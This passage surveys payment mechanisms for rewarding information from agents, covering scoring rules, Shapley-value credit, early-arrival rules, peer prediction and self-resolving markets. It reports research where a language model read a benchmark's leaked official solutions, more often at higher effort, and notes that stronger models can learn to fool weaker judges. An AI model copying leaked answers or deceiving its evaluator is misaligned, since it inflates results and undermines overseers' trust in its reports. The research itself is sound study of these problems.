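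Payments can also depend on when an agent reports, but this doesn't always make it search harder. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) models a forecaster that looks each period for evidence, such as a red flag in a company's accounts. If the reward for finding nothing rises over time, the forecaster can stop working and lie about its findings. A single report at the end is enough to get the most effort if a flag settles the answer, if only one kind of flag can turn up, or if finding nothing leaves the forecaster's belief unchanged. In other cases, the principal may need rewards that change over time. The forecaster has no rivals and the principal doesn't need an early answer, so the result concerns only effort.

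A principal that can check evidence directly can also pay a bonus for proof. In *Brave New Data* (2026), an agent searches for a certificate that proves one of two answers and receives the bonus if it produces one. The agent can only find proof of a true answer. If it believes "yes" is true with probability 20%, and a search finds proof half the time when the answer is true, its chance of success is 10%. A search that costs 1 therefore needs a bonus of at least 10, compared with 2.5 for proof of "no".

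Sometimes the principal has only its own noisy evidence about the answer, as in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025). Suppose it pays the agent 1 whenever the agent's choice matches a check that is right 90% of the time, and the check's errors are independent of the agent's. In Case A, the highest cost the agent will accept to find information falls from 0.30 to 0.24.

If the principal sets many similar tasks, it can also learn how much to pay. In *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) study agents that can either examine a task at a fixed cost or report a random label for free. The principal starts with no knowledge of the agents' skills and adjusts its payments as reports come in. Its total overpayment grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so the average overpayment per task shrinks.

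### What extra effort buys from a language model

Reimbursing each agent for the tokens it uses would be simpler, but it pays for effort whether or not the effort produces anything, and the principal often can't tell whether it did. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight language models at different settings for reasoning effort. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol on a software-engineering benchmark, the average cost of such tasks rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high effort.

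Some of the extra effort went into finding answers that already existed. The benchmark's files included a history that could reveal the official solution. Sol read that solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. A principal that paid by the token would have paid more for this copying than for many of the solutions that Sol worked out using few tokens.

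The results also raise doubts about the smooth access function that Schoenebeck and colleagues assume. On another benchmark, when Sol's effort was raised from high to extra-high, it solved five tasks it had previously failed and failed eight it had previously solved. These results don't show that extra effort did harm, because each task ran only once per setting, and repeated runs on a third benchmark produced such reversals about as often as chance would. But they suggest that near the top of the range, more spending may add little or nothing to the chance of success.

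Sun and colleagues found a cheaper policy of starting at the lowest effort and moving to the highest only after a correctness check failed. For every model and benchmark, this matched or beat the success rate of always using the highest effort, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models. It requires a reliable check that the principal can run immediately, which a forecaster of future events doesn't have.

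## Can credit be shared fairly and still reward early arrival?

In Case B, where the answer depends on two private coin flips, a market scoring rule pays the first agent 0 bits and the second 1 bit. Marginal-contribution payments give each agent 1 bit, for an answer worth only 1 bit in total. An alternative is to split 1 bit between them. Cooperative game theory, which studies how people might divide what they produce together, offers several ways to choose the split.

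### Information as something a group produces

Conitzer connected this theory to prediction markets. In his model, all the agents report their evidence at the same time, and the principal works out the forecast. Any group of agents is a *coalition*. Its value is the score of the forecast that uses the whole group's evidence, minus the score of the prior:

v(C) = S(forecast from C's evidence, outcome) − S(prior, outcome).

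Once the principal has this number for every group, it can divide the total by any rule that cooperative game theory provides.

In Conitzer's example, agents 1 and 2 hold the same evidence and agent 3 holds different evidence. Either piece alone puts the probability of an event at 70%, both together put it at 90%, and the event happens. If the principal scores each agent on its own evidence, all three receive the same amount. The principal then pays twice for the same evidence, and would pay the full amount again to every additional agent that held it. Conitzer suggests that agent 3 should earn more because no other agent has its evidence.

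The table shows the payments in bits under four rules, if the prior is 50% and the principal uses the logarithmic rule.

| Rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score each agent separately | 0.485 | 0.485 | 0.485 | 1.456 |
| Pay for improvements, in the order 1, 2, 3 | 0.485 | 0 | 0.363 | 0.848 |
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 0 | 0.363 | 0.363 |
| Shapley value | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.404 | 0.848 |

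The pooled evidence is worth 0.848 bits. Marginal-contribution credits add up to less than half of that, because the group could do without agent 1 or agent 2 as long as it kept the other.

### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is an agent's added value averaged over every order in which the agents could have arrived. With n agents there are n! orders, and agent i receives

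(1/n!) Σ [v(i and everyone before i) − v(everyone before i)],

summed over all of them. In any one order, the added values sum to the value of the whole group, so the averages do too. The principal pays exactly what the pooled information is worth under its scoring rule, and its maximum loss is the same as under a market scoring rule.

In Case B, the first agent adds nothing and the second adds 1 bit in either order, so each agent's Shapley value is half a bit. The agent that did the groundwork now receives as much as the one that completed the answer, and neither gains by making the other go first. In Case A, two agents with separate signals each receive the average of 0.278 and 0.182, which is 0.230 bits.

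Conitzer proves that honest reporting maximises an agent's expected Shapley payment if the others are honest. Honesty is best in any fixed order, as under a market scoring rule, and it remains best when payments are averaged over orders. But the proof assumes that the agent doesn't know the others' evidence. If it did, it would generally want to report that evidence as well. Conitzer's agents can't do this because they report simultaneously, but in a sequence every agent after the first can.

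### What a copier earns

Suppose one agent in Case A finds a signal and another repeats it, and the principal credits both with the evidence. Either report alone is worth 0.278 bits, and the two together are worth the same amount, so each agent's Shapley value is 0.139 bits. With nine copiers, the finder would get 0.028 bits.

A copier can even earn more than the agents it copies. Suppose two agents report separate signals and a third, with no signal of its own, repeats both. The third report alone is worth as much as all three together. The Shapley formula gives the copier 0.214 bits and each of the other two agents 0.123 bits. Without the copier, those two would have received 0.230 bits each.

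In Case B, copying undoes the repair. If the second agent reports both its own flip and the first agent's, its report contains the whole answer. The first agent's report then adds nothing, whether it is counted first or second, so the Shapley values are 0 and 1, the same split as under a market scoring rule. The half-bit shares depend on the principal knowing which agent found which flip.

Sharing credit for identical evidence is sometimes appropriate. If two agents each ran their own search and found the same document, the Shapley formula would give them 0.139 bits each, while a market scoring rule would credit only the faster one. The Shapley formula can't distinguish this case from copying, because it uses only what the reports contain. An agent could exploit the same weakness by reporting under two names.

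Conitzer also proves that two plausible requirements leave marginal-contribution payments as the only option:

- An agent receives the full value of its evidence if nobody else reports any.
- An agent that alone reports two facts receives what it would get for reporting just one of them alone, plus what it would get for the other if somebody else had already reported the first.

If the two facts are the same, these requirements imply that an agent is paid nothing for repeating another agent's fact. The Shapley value meets the first requirement but not the second, so a principal that insists on both cannot also have payments add up to what the information is worth.

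### Working out what each group knows

To calculate Shapley values, the principal needs a forecast for every possible group of agents, which means 8 forecasts for three agents and 1,024 for ten. It also needs to know what each piece of evidence implies, and even finding nothing may be evidence. In another of Conitzer's examples, an agent finds proof of "yes" half the time when "yes" is true and never when it is false. If the prior is 50% and the agent finds nothing, the probability of "yes" falls to one third.

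Conitzer acknowledges that his model isn't practical as it stands, and proposes dividing the work between two kinds of agents. "Information agents" report evidence in ordinary language, one at a time. After each report, "probability agents" judge what the evidence implies and update the forecast under a market scoring rule. They may have no evidence of their own. Each information agent gets credit for the improvement in the forecast that followed its report.

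That design values the reports in only one order. Shapley values would also require a forecast based on, say, the third report alone, and people who have already read the first two may find it hard to ignore them. Language models might be better suited, since the principal can give each group of reports to a fresh copy.

The principal also cannot assume that the group values follow a convenient pattern. Conitzer proves that for any list of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, one for each group, some set of signals produces it. The pattern determines whether any rule can divide the values fairly and still encourage agents to arrive early.

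### Three requirements for early arrival

Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Incentives for Early Arrival in Cooperative Games*, study players who join a project one after another, such as investors in a start-up. After each arrival, the rule must divide all the value created so far, without knowing who else might come, and the division is final. They set three requirements:

- **Shares never fall.** No player's total share decreases when somebody else joins, so nobody has a reason to leave.
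- **Delay never pays.** If the order of the other players stays the same, a player never gets more by arriving later.
- **Shares are fair on average.** A player's share, averaged over all possible orders of arrival, equals its Shapley value.

Giving everything to the first arrival meets the first two requirements, but it is unfair because that player may have contributed nothing. Another rule recalculates the Shapley values after every arrival. The final shares then don't depend on the order, so players never gain by delaying, but a player's share can fall as others join. In an example from Ge and colleagues, Alice is worth 3 on her own, Bob is worth 2 and together they are worth 4, so Alice's share drops from 3 to 2.5 when Bob joins. In Case A, the first agent's share would drop from 0.278 to 0.230 bits when the second reported.

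A third option is to credit each player with the value it adds on arrival, as a market scoring rule does. Shares then never fall, and their average over all arrival orders is the Shapley value by definition. But a player can gain by waiting. In the same example, Alice gets 3 if she arrives before Carol and 4 if she arrives just after her, because Carol is worth 1 alone and 5 with Alice.

Ge and colleagues prove that this third rule meets all three requirements only when the value function is *submodular*, which is the weak version of Chen and Waggoner's definition of substitutes. This is because arriving one place later adds one more player to the group already there, and the value function is submodular exactly when the extra player never increases what the latecomer adds.

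### Paying the first indispensable player

For other value functions, Ge and colleagues propose a rule they call Rewarding the First Critical Player. It applies to all-or-nothing projects, where a group is worth either 0 or 1 and adding members never lowers its value. When an arrival raises the value from 0 to 1, every player present whose removal would bring it back to 0 is a *critical player*. The critical player that arrived earliest receives the whole 1.

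In Case B, both agents are critical once the second has reported its flip, so the first receives the full bit and the second receives nothing. A market scoring rule does the opposite. Averaged over both orders, each agent still receives half a bit, as the Shapley value requires. The principal now rewards groundwork, but only when someone builds on it.

The general proof of fairness uses the same symmetry. It starts with any order in which one player completes the project and an earlier one collects the reward, then swaps their positions. The same group is present when the project is completed, so the player that originally collected the reward now completes the project. Pairing the orders this way shows that each player collects the reward as often as it completes the project, and that frequency is its Shapley value.

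The rule does not work well when two agents can supply the same missing information. Suppose Alice knows one flip, and Bob and Carol both know the other. The answer is available once Alice and either Bob or Carol have reported. Ge, Zhang and Zhao (2025) work through a game with this structure in *Fair Incentives for Early Arrival in 0-1 Cooperative Games*.

| Order of arrival | Critical players | Who receives the bit |
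|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Carol | Alice and Bob | Alice |
| Alice, Carol, Bob | Alice and Carol | Alice |
| Bob, Alice, Carol | Bob and Alice | Bob |
| Bob, Carol, Alice | Alice | Alice |
| Carol, Alice, Bob | Carol and Alice | Carol |
| Carol, Bob, Alice | Alice | Alice |

Alice collects the bit in four of the six arrival orders, which matches her Shapley value of 2/3. But if Bob has arrived and Carol hasn't, Alice gets nothing by arriving now. If she waits for Carol, she gets the whole bit, because Bob and Carol can then replace each other and neither is critical.

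### When no rule works

No other rule can solve this game either. When only Alice and Bob have arrived, the principal doesn't know whether Carol will come, so the shares must be fair for the pair alone. Alice's share when she arrives before Bob and her share when she arrives after him must therefore add up to 1. Carol's later arrival can't change them, because it creates no new value and no share may fall. The same reasoning applies to Alice and Carol, so Alice's shares total 2 across the four orders in which she doesn't come last. Her Shapley value of 2/3 is an average over all six orders, so her shares must total 4. She must therefore receive the full bit in both orders where she comes last. If arriving later must never increase her share, she must also receive the full bit when she comes earlier. But then her shares in the two orders with Bob would add up to 2 instead of 1.

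For all-or-nothing values, Ge and colleagues prove that no rule can meet the three requirements if some player is worth nothing alone but is the only critical member of some group, as Alice is here. In every other case, the first-critical-player rule meets them. A rule therefore exists whenever the players are all substitutes (submodular values) or all complements (supermodular values). The difficulty comes from mixtures of the two, as in this example, where Bob and Carol are substitutes for each other and both complement Alice.

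Such mixtures are likely to be common among AI agents. Suppose several agents can run the same web search, but its result is useful only when combined with what another agent knows. That other agent is in Alice's position.

When values aren't all-or-nothing, Ge and colleagues split them into layers that are. They take the smallest positive value that any group has, subtract it from every group with a positive value and repeat until nothing remains. All the credit for a layer goes to its first critical player. In Case A, using average values, the first layer is worth 0.278 bits to any group with at least one agent, and the second is worth 0.182 bits to the pair. The first agent to report is the first critical player in both layers, so it receives all 0.460 bits and the second agent receives nothing. This meets all three requirements, but so does crediting each agent with what it adds, and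 that method gives the second agent 0.182 bits.

Under the layered rule, shares never fall and always average to the Shapley values. An agent never gains by delaying if the first-critical-player rule works in every layer. Ge, Zhang and colleagues' *Incentives for Early Arrival in Cooperative Games (Extended Abstract)* (2025) lists as an open problem which general value functions allow a rule that meets all three requirements.

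Dividing costs is easier. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives for Early Arrival in Cost Sharing*, study how players can share the cost of a joint service so that early arrivals pay less. Their rule shuffles the order of arrival and charges each player the extra cost it causes in the new order. It meets the corresponding requirements for every cost function that never falls as players join. Zhao (2025), in *Incentives for Early Arrival*, explains why the first-critical-player rule can't simply be reversed. Earlier players are happy to receive part of the value that a newcomer creates, but they may leave if a newcomer increases their bill. A principal can't avoid the impossibility by charging agents for the uncertainty that remains, because that "cost" falls as agents join.

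### Sharing the reward more evenly

Under the first-critical-player rule, an essential contributor can end up with nothing. The average reward over all orders may be fair, but only one order happens. Zhao adds that this is a serious problem when contributing costs money, because nobody will pay to join a project if all the value they bring goes to somebody else. In Case B, an agent that knows it will report second won't look for a flip if finding one costs anything. The first agent then gets nothing either.

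Dividing the reward equally among the critical players seems fairer, but it can encourage players to wait. In an example from Ge, Zhang and Zhao, a project needs Alice, Bob and either Carol or Dan. If Carol, Alice and Bob arrive in that order, Bob completes the project and all three are critical, so Bob gets 1/3. If Bob waits until Dan has arrived, neither Carol nor Dan is critical, so Bob gets 1/2.

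Their Egalitarian Value-Sharing rule removes this incentive by moving the last arrival earlier in the order. The rule moves Bob earlier as long as he would still complete the project and doesn't pass another critical player. He receives the share an equal split would have given him at that position, and the remaining critical players divide the rest.

| Order of arrival | Equal split | Egalitarian Value-Sharing |
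|---|---|---|
| Carol, Alice, Bob, Dan | 1/3 each to Carol, Alice and Bob | 1/3 each to Carol, Alice and Bob |
| Carol, Alice, Dan, Bob | 1/2 each to Alice and Bob | 2/3 to Alice, 1/3 to Bob |

Ge, Zhang and Zhao prove that this rule meets the three requirements for every all-or-nothing value function for which any rule can. They compare it with other rules that meet these requirements and never give the later of two interchangeable players the larger share. None of those rules gives critical players a larger minimum share, and none that also ignores players' identities has a smaller average squared distance from the Shapley values.

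In Case B, Egalitarian Value-Sharing gives each agent half a bit in either order. This covers both agents' search costs if neither exceeds half a bit, but it gives the first agent no bonus for being first. The requirement is only that an agent never earns more by delaying, so an agent that earns the same either way may still delay. A principal that wants to reward speed can use a more general version of the rule with declining weights. If the weights for first and second place are 2 and 1, the first agent in Case B receives 2/3 of a bit and the second receives 1/3.

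These results are theorems about players who calculate their payoffs correctly. Zhao recommends experiments to find out which divisions people consider fair when they see only one order of arrival.

### How information differs from these models

In these models, a player contributes by joining, and everybody can see when that happens. An AI agent, however, can join a discussion immediately, post something vague and withhold its evidence. The principal can record when the evidence appears in the transcript, but not when the agent found it. The test of whether a player gains by delaying also holds the order of the other players fixed. In a real discussion, one agent's silence may lead another to search for the same evidence or to report sooner.

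The models also assume that a group's value is publicly known as soon as its members have arrived. But a forecast's value depends on the outcome, which the principal may not learn for months, and new evidence can lower that value. If the first signal in Case A is positive and the answer turns out to be "yes", the first agent's evidence alone is worth 0.68 bits. But if the second signal is negative, the pooled forecast returns to 50% and the two agents' evidence together is worth nothing. More information never lowers the *average* value, but the theorems don't cover actual scores that rise and fall.

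If the principal paid immediately for how much each report should reduce its uncertainty on average, it would have no outcome to check the reports against. An agent in Case A could then raise its payment from 0.28 to 0.71 bits by claiming that its signal was right 95% of the time rather than 80%.

If the principal waits for the outcome, it can calculate Shapley values once, at the end, instead of fixing the shares on arrival. The order of arrival would then make no difference, and a share that fell along the way would matter less because nobody would have received it yet. This avoids the impossibility result, even for Alice, Bob and Carol, provided that the principal knows who found what.

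Copying is harder to avoid, because an agent can get another's evidence by reading it, whereas an investor can't get a rival's money by watching the rival invest. In Case B, if the second agent repeats the first agent's flip along with its own, and the principal credits the second agent with both, the second agent becomes the only critical player. It then receives the whole bit under both the first-critical-player rule and Egalitarian Value-Sharing.

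The principal could instead credit each fact only to the agent that reported it first. The Shapley values in Case B would then return to half a bit each, and a copier in Case A would receive nothing. But someone would have to judge whether two differently worded reports state the same fact, and crediting only the first report would again give agents a reason to race.

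## How can early reports be paid when the truth is never observed?

Market scoring rules, marginal-contribution payments and Shapley values all require the outcome to be known. A principal that asks whether a past policy worked may never learn the answer, in which case it can only compare forecasts with each other. *Peer prediction* pays an agent based on how its report compares with other agents' reports, not with the truth. The agent whose report the principal uses for the comparison is the *reference agent*.

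Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 schemes of this kind and advises against using them when the principal can observe the truth. Even a small chance of checking is enough. If the principal checks one answer in ten, chosen at random, and pays a proper score on it, honesty still has the highest expected payment. Multiplying the payment by ten makes the incentive as strong as if every answer were checked. Peer prediction is for questions whose answers can never be checked, or will arrive too late for anyone to care about the payment.

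### Paying for agreement

The simplest scheme pays two agents when their answers match. In 2004 Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built a computer game on this rule, in which two players scored if they gave the same picture the same label. Lehmann imagines a player who recognises the animal in the picture as an Iberian lynx. The other player probably doesn't know that, so the first does better to type "lynx" than the more useful "Iberian lynx".

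The same thing happens with evidence. Suppose a principal asks whether a piece of software has a serious flaw, and everyone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that it does. Two agents inspect it separately, and each inspection gives the right result 80% of the time. An agent whose inspection indicates a flaw now puts the chance of a flaw at 31%, and the chance that the other inspection also indicates one at 38%. If the other agent is honest, "no flaw" will match its answer 62% of the time. So the agent says "no flaw", and the principal never learns that its inspection indicated one.

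Asking for probabilities doesn't help. In Case A, where the prior is 50% and each signal is right 80% of the time, let the principal pay each agent for how close its forecast is to the other's. An agent with a positive signal believes "yes" with probability 80%. It expects the other agent to hold a positive signal with probability 68%, so on average it expects an honest forecast of

0.68 × 80% + 0.32 × 20% = 61%,

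and 61% is what it should report. But the other agent can do the same calculation. If each expects the other to shade its forecast in this way, the best report falls to 54%, and further rounds of reasoning bring it ever closer to the prior.

The agents could also settle on any other number. For example, if each expects the other to report 99% regardless of its evidence, each does best to report 99% too. Economists call this an *uninformative equilibrium*, because the reports don't depend on anyone's evidence. Anyone designing a scheme that pays for agreement has to deal with this problem.

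### Scoring what a report predicts

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a better comparison in 2005 and gave peer prediction its name. As Lehmann describes it, the principal asks each agent only for its signal. The principal then uses the reported signal to calculate the probability of each possible report from the reference agent, and scores this prediction with a proper scoring rule. The principal must know the prior and the accuracy of the signals to do this.

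In the software example, the principal initially expects the reference agent to report a flaw with probability 26%. This rises to 38% if the first agent reports a flaw and falls to 22% if it reports no flaw. Under the logarithmic rule, the first agent's payment can be the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the reference agent's actual report. The payments in bits are as follows:

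| First agent's report | Reference agent reports a flaw | Reference agent reports no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | 0.56 | −0.27 |
| No flaw | −0.27 | 0.08 |

The reward for agreeing on the surprising answer is now almost seven times the reward for agreeing on the expected one. An agent that has found signs of a flaw still thinks the other agent will probably report no flaw, but it expects to gain 0.05 bits by reporting those signs and to lose 0.05 bits by denying them, so honesty is an equilibrium.

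Two agents who report honestly earn an average of 0.02 bits each. If both instead always report a flaw without looking, they earn 0.56 bits each, and neither can earn more by changing strategy alone.

People find such equilibria quickly. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams had online workers play a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds, with the possible earnings shown. The workers soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid more, while a control group on fixed pay was more truthful. Lehmann adds that the test favoured fixed pay, because participants only had to report a signal they already had. Fixed pay gives nobody a reason to gather one. The repetition helped the workers coordinate, and an AI agent in training would play far more rounds.

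A related scheme, Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004), asks each agent for its own answer and for a prediction of how the others will answer, so the principal no longer needs to know the prior. But most experiments on it simply told participants that honesty would maximise their pay. According to Lehmann, these experiments show that people respond to being told this, but provide little evidence about the payment rule itself. He concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend any of these schemes for practical use.

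### Why most schemes ignore order

In all these schemes, the agents report without seeing one another's reports. Agreement is evidence only if the reference agent didn't copy. In the software example, if the reference agent copies the first report, the first agent earns 0.56 bits for reporting a flaw, whatever its inspection found.

Parallel reporting prevents this, but it also removes the sequence, so there is no early information to credit. Agents can't build on what others found, and the principal has to combine the reports itself.

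The principal can restore a sequence by choosing a reference agent that knows much more than the agent being scored. Lehmann describes a trial by Karger and co-authors (2021) in which 1,284 people worked on ten forecasting tasks. Some received fixed pay, some a proper score against the outcome, and some a score for predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with excellent records. Those scored against superforecasters were more accurate than those on fixed pay and not significantly less accurate than those scored against the outcome. But the superforecasters' own pay depended on the outcomes, which gave them a reason to be honest that doesn't exist when no outcome is ever observed.

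The following table shows why a well-informed reference agent helps. It gives the best report in Case A for an agent that believes "yes" with probability 80% and is paid for how close its report is to the reference agent's forecast. The reference agent doesn't see that report.

| Signals the reference agent holds | Best report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 10 | 78% |

With enough independent signals, the reference agent almost knows the answer, and predicting its forecast becomes nearly the same task as predicting the truth.

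### A market that resolves itself

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, get those extra signals from the agents who report later. Their market works as follows:

1. Agents arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and reports its own forecast once.
2. After each report, a random draw closes the market with probability α.
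3. The last forecast, r, takes the place of the outcome.
4. The last k agents receive a flat fee R, and the principal scores everybody before them against r.

For a yes-or-no question, an agent that moves the forecast from p to q receives

r log(q/p) + (1 − r) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

This is the payment from a logarithmic market scoring rule, averaged as if "yes" were true with probability r. An agent that moves the forecast from 50% to 80% would earn 0.68 bits if the answer were known to be "yes" and lose 1.32 if it were "no". If the final forecast is 95%, it receives

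0.95 × 0.68 − 0.05 × 1.32 = 0.58 bits.

The principal can also run this as a market in which each Yes share pays r instead of 1. The agent buys two Yes shares for 1.32 and later receives 2 × 0.95 = 1.90, again a profit of 0.58.

Because the principal compares every agent with the same final forecast, the intermediate terms cancel when the payments are added up. For a yes-or-no question that opens at 50%, the total can't exceed 1 bit plus k flat fees. Srinivasan and colleagues also consider comparing each agent with whoever reports k places later, which would let the principal pay sooner but puts no limit on the total. If k is even, agents can alternate between forecasts of 0% and 100%. Each one then appears to correct its predecessor completely and agrees exactly with its reference agent, so in theory they all earn an infinite amount.

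### Two temptations and the size of k

An agent in such a market might hedge towards the prior or try to mislead the final agent. Hedging is a problem only if the final agent can't see the report. If the final agent sees the report and believes it, an honest agent expects the final forecast to equal its own belief on average, so it has no reason to hedge.

But if the final agent sees an earlier agent's report, that report can mislead it. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the market opens at 50% and the first agent's signal leads it to believe either 49% or 99%. The second and final agent knows almost nothing and can change the odds by only 1%. Suppose the first agent believes 49%. If it reports 49%, the final forecast stays near 49% and the first agent earns almost nothing. If it falsely reports 99%, the final forecast is about 99% and the first agent earns 0.92 bits.

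The remedy is to put enough independent evidence between the agent and the final forecast to wash the lie out. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty strictly maximises an agent's expected payment if the reference agent has at least k signals that the agent can't see, where

k > log[(B − 1/B) log B / (8τ²η²(1 − η)²)] / [−log(1 − δ)], with B = (1 − η)/η.

The logarithms here are natural, and three properties of the signals determine the result:

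- **η** is the smallest probability of any signal under either answer. It is low if some signals are very strong.
- **1 − δ** measures how similar the signals look under "yes" and under "no", for the least informative agent. For each possible signal, take the square root of its probability under "yes" times its probability under "no", and add these up. The sum is 1 if the signal is useless.
- **τ** is the gap between an agent's two most similar signals, measured in log odds. A small gap makes it easy to pass one signal off as the other.

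In Case A, η is 0.2, 1 − δ is 2√(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.8 and τ is 2 log 4 = 2.77. The formula gives k > 5.35, so six later agents are enough, though fewer would also work. At the opening forecast of 50%, an agent with a positive signal expects to gain 0.28 bits by reporting it honestly. If it claims the opposite, it expects to lose 0.04 bits even with only one later signal.

Groups whose signals differ in accuracy need far more agents. If some signals are right 80% of the time and others only 60%, the same formula requires k = 179. It takes many weak later signals to outweigh a strong false one, and the guarantee has to cover the worst case. The principal also needs to know these properties of the signals to calculate k. Without τ, it can only choose a k that limits how much an agent could gain by lying.

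If k is large enough, it is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium for everyone to report honestly. The proof assumes that agents are risk-neutral, share a common prior and update by Bayes' rule. Their signals must be independent given the answer, and each must be informative but not conclusive. The theorem therefore does not cover Case B, in which the answer depends on two coin flips, or agents that have read the same document.

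### What early finders and copiers earn

Under these assumptions, the order of reports affects scores exactly as it does in a market scoring rule. An honest agent expects the final forecast to equal its own belief, so its expected score is the same as if the principal could see the truth. An agent that repeats the current forecast still scores zero, whatever the final forecast is.

The flat fee, R, can reward an agent for copying. Suppose the principal wants to score 20 agents on average and pays the fee to the last six (k = 6). Srinivasan and colleagues suggest closing the market with probability 1/(20 + 6) after each report. Each agent then has a 79% chance of being scored and a 21% chance of being among the last six and receiving the fee. A copier has the same 21% chance of receiving the fee, so it expects 0.21R. The principal can prevent this by setting R to zero, but then the last six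 agents get nothing for their evidence.

A flat fee of any size gives agents no reason to search, because they receive it with or without a signal. The last k agents receive only this fee, even though their information determines what everyone else earns. But when they report, they don't know that they will be among the last k. The random stop gives every agent the same 79% chance of a score, so the incentive to search is weaker but doesn't disappear. The first agent in Case A expects 0.22 bits for its signal instead of 0.278, and the principal can make up the difference by scaling up the scores. With k at 179, the chance of a score would fall to 41%, and the market would need 199 agents on average to score 20 of them.

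This protection fails if agents can guess when the market will close, for instance because they know the principal's budget. It also fails in a variant Srinivasan and colleagues mention, in which the principal puts k trusted agents at the end. Those agents know they will receive only the fee, so the principal must motivate them to look for evidence in some other way. The theorem takes the signals as given, and the case in which agents must work to obtain them remains open.

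Copying does more damage here than in a market with a real outcome. If every later agent repeats what it reads, an agent that moves the forecast from 50% to 99% without evidence earns 0.92 bits, while an honest move to 80% earns 0.28. Six copies of one report are not six independent signals, and Gong and colleagues found that language models often do adopt earlier answers.

The same pattern can also be an equilibrium, in which each agent reports 99% because it expects the others to. Every agent after the first then scores zero, which is less than if they were all honest, and Srinivasan and colleagues think this removes most of the appeal of uninformative equilibria. But the first agent still gets its 0.92 bits, so the only reward for being early goes to an agent that found nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments on the market but report none.

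### A play-money market for scientific hypotheses

Forecasts alone may not tell later agents enough. *Collective Intelligence in Science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) gives an example with a true hypothesis H and two rival explanations, A and B, where each of the three has a prior of one third. One expert knows that A is false, and another knows that B is false. Each therefore gives H a probability of 50%, though together they could prove it. If they share only their probabilities, the result depends on what each assumes about the other. They reach 100% if they assume they have ruled out different rivals, stay at 50% if they assume they have ruled out the same one, and settle at 69% if they think every degree of overlap is equally likely.

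Osipov and Osipov propose a market with a public chat. Every participant starts with the same amount of play money, and the market can close only after a stated period without trades. The principal then draws the result at random, using the final price as the probability of "yes". If the price ends at 70%, Yes shares have a 70% chance of paying out. Finally, the principal hands out real rewards in proportion to the play money each participant holds.

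The organisers invite everyone to trade as if the truth of the hypothesis would decide the result, and then to publish their evidence. In the example, the first expert buys Yes shares at 1/3 and then posts the evidence against A, which moves the price to 1/2. The second buys at 1/2 and then posts the evidence against B, which moves the price to 1. The first earns 2/3 per share in profit and the second earns 1/2. A participant who waits to read the evidence and buys after the price has adjusted can expect no profit.

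This is an attractive way to pay for early findings. The expert profits by trading before anyone else knows what it found. It has to publish the finding to collect, because its play money is limited and it can't move the price far by trading alone. Its profit depends on how many shares it can buy at the old price, and therefore on its budget as well as its evidence.

Osipov and Osipov prove that following the invitation is an equilibrium, meaning that experts who expect the others to follow it do best to follow it too. In their model, experts can prove true claims but not false ones, and there are enough uninformed traders to move the price quickly to whatever the public evidence supports. If each piece of evidence only rules out some of the ways H could be true or some of the ways it could be false, trading continues until the participants have settled the question or published all their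 evidence.

The coin flips of Case B don't have this form. Publishing one flip leaves the price at 50%, so its holder has nothing to gain by trading and no reason to post it. Osipov and Osipov expect such situations to be rare, but they have no data on this and haven't tested the market. They cite a laboratory experiment by Almenberg, Kittlitz and Pfeiffer (2009), where participants traded on the order in which three genes activate one another. The final price was right every time when the evidence was public, but when each participant's evidence stayed private, the market failed to combine it in half the cases.

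### Scoring forecasters against their best peers

Peer reports can also be useful when outcomes are observed, because a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. If an event with a true probability of 5% happens, a forecaster who said 60% looks better than one who said 6%. In a contest with a single winner, this luck also encourages people to exaggerate, since an extreme forecast has a better chance of finishing first.

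*WOMAC*, or "wisdom of the most accurate crowd" (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), replaces each outcome with an estimate built from the best forecasters' predictions. To score one forecaster on one question, the method ranks all the other forecasters by their accuracy on the other questions, averages the top few per cent's forecasts on this question, and measures how far the forecaster was from that average.

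Researchers tested WOMAC on two sets of human forecasts, one with 1,683 people and 50 questions and the other with 304 people and 58 questions. From each set they drew random samples of 5 to 40 questions, in steps of five, with 150 samples of each size. They scored everybody on each sample and checked how well the scores predicted accuracy on ten other questions. WOMAC scores predicted this accuracy better than ordinary scores did in both sets, though the advantage was smaller in the second.

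Those forecasters weren't working under WOMAC, so the test doesn't show how people would behave if they were. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honesty is an equilibrium in a contest that scores forecasters against the true probability itself, but they don't prove it for WOMAC, which uses only an estimate.

WOMAC needs outcomes to identify the best forecasters, but it doesn't need an outcome for the question it is scoring. A principal with both checkable and uncheckable questions might therefore use the checkable ones to choose reference agents for the rest, though nobody has yet tested this. It still wouldn't reward early reports, because WOMAC ignores when a forecast arrived. An agent that waited and copied the leading forecasters would score very well.

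### Evaluating and training language models

Developers face the same problem when a model's answers are too hard for anyone to check. They often use another model as the judge, but a stronger model can learn to fool a weaker judge. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction instead.

Several models, the participants, answer the same question separately. A further model, the expert, estimates how likely it would be for participant t to produce the answer that it actually gave. The expert then reads the answer from participant s and makes the estimate again. Participant s receives

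log Pr(answer of t | answer of s) − log Pr(answer of t),

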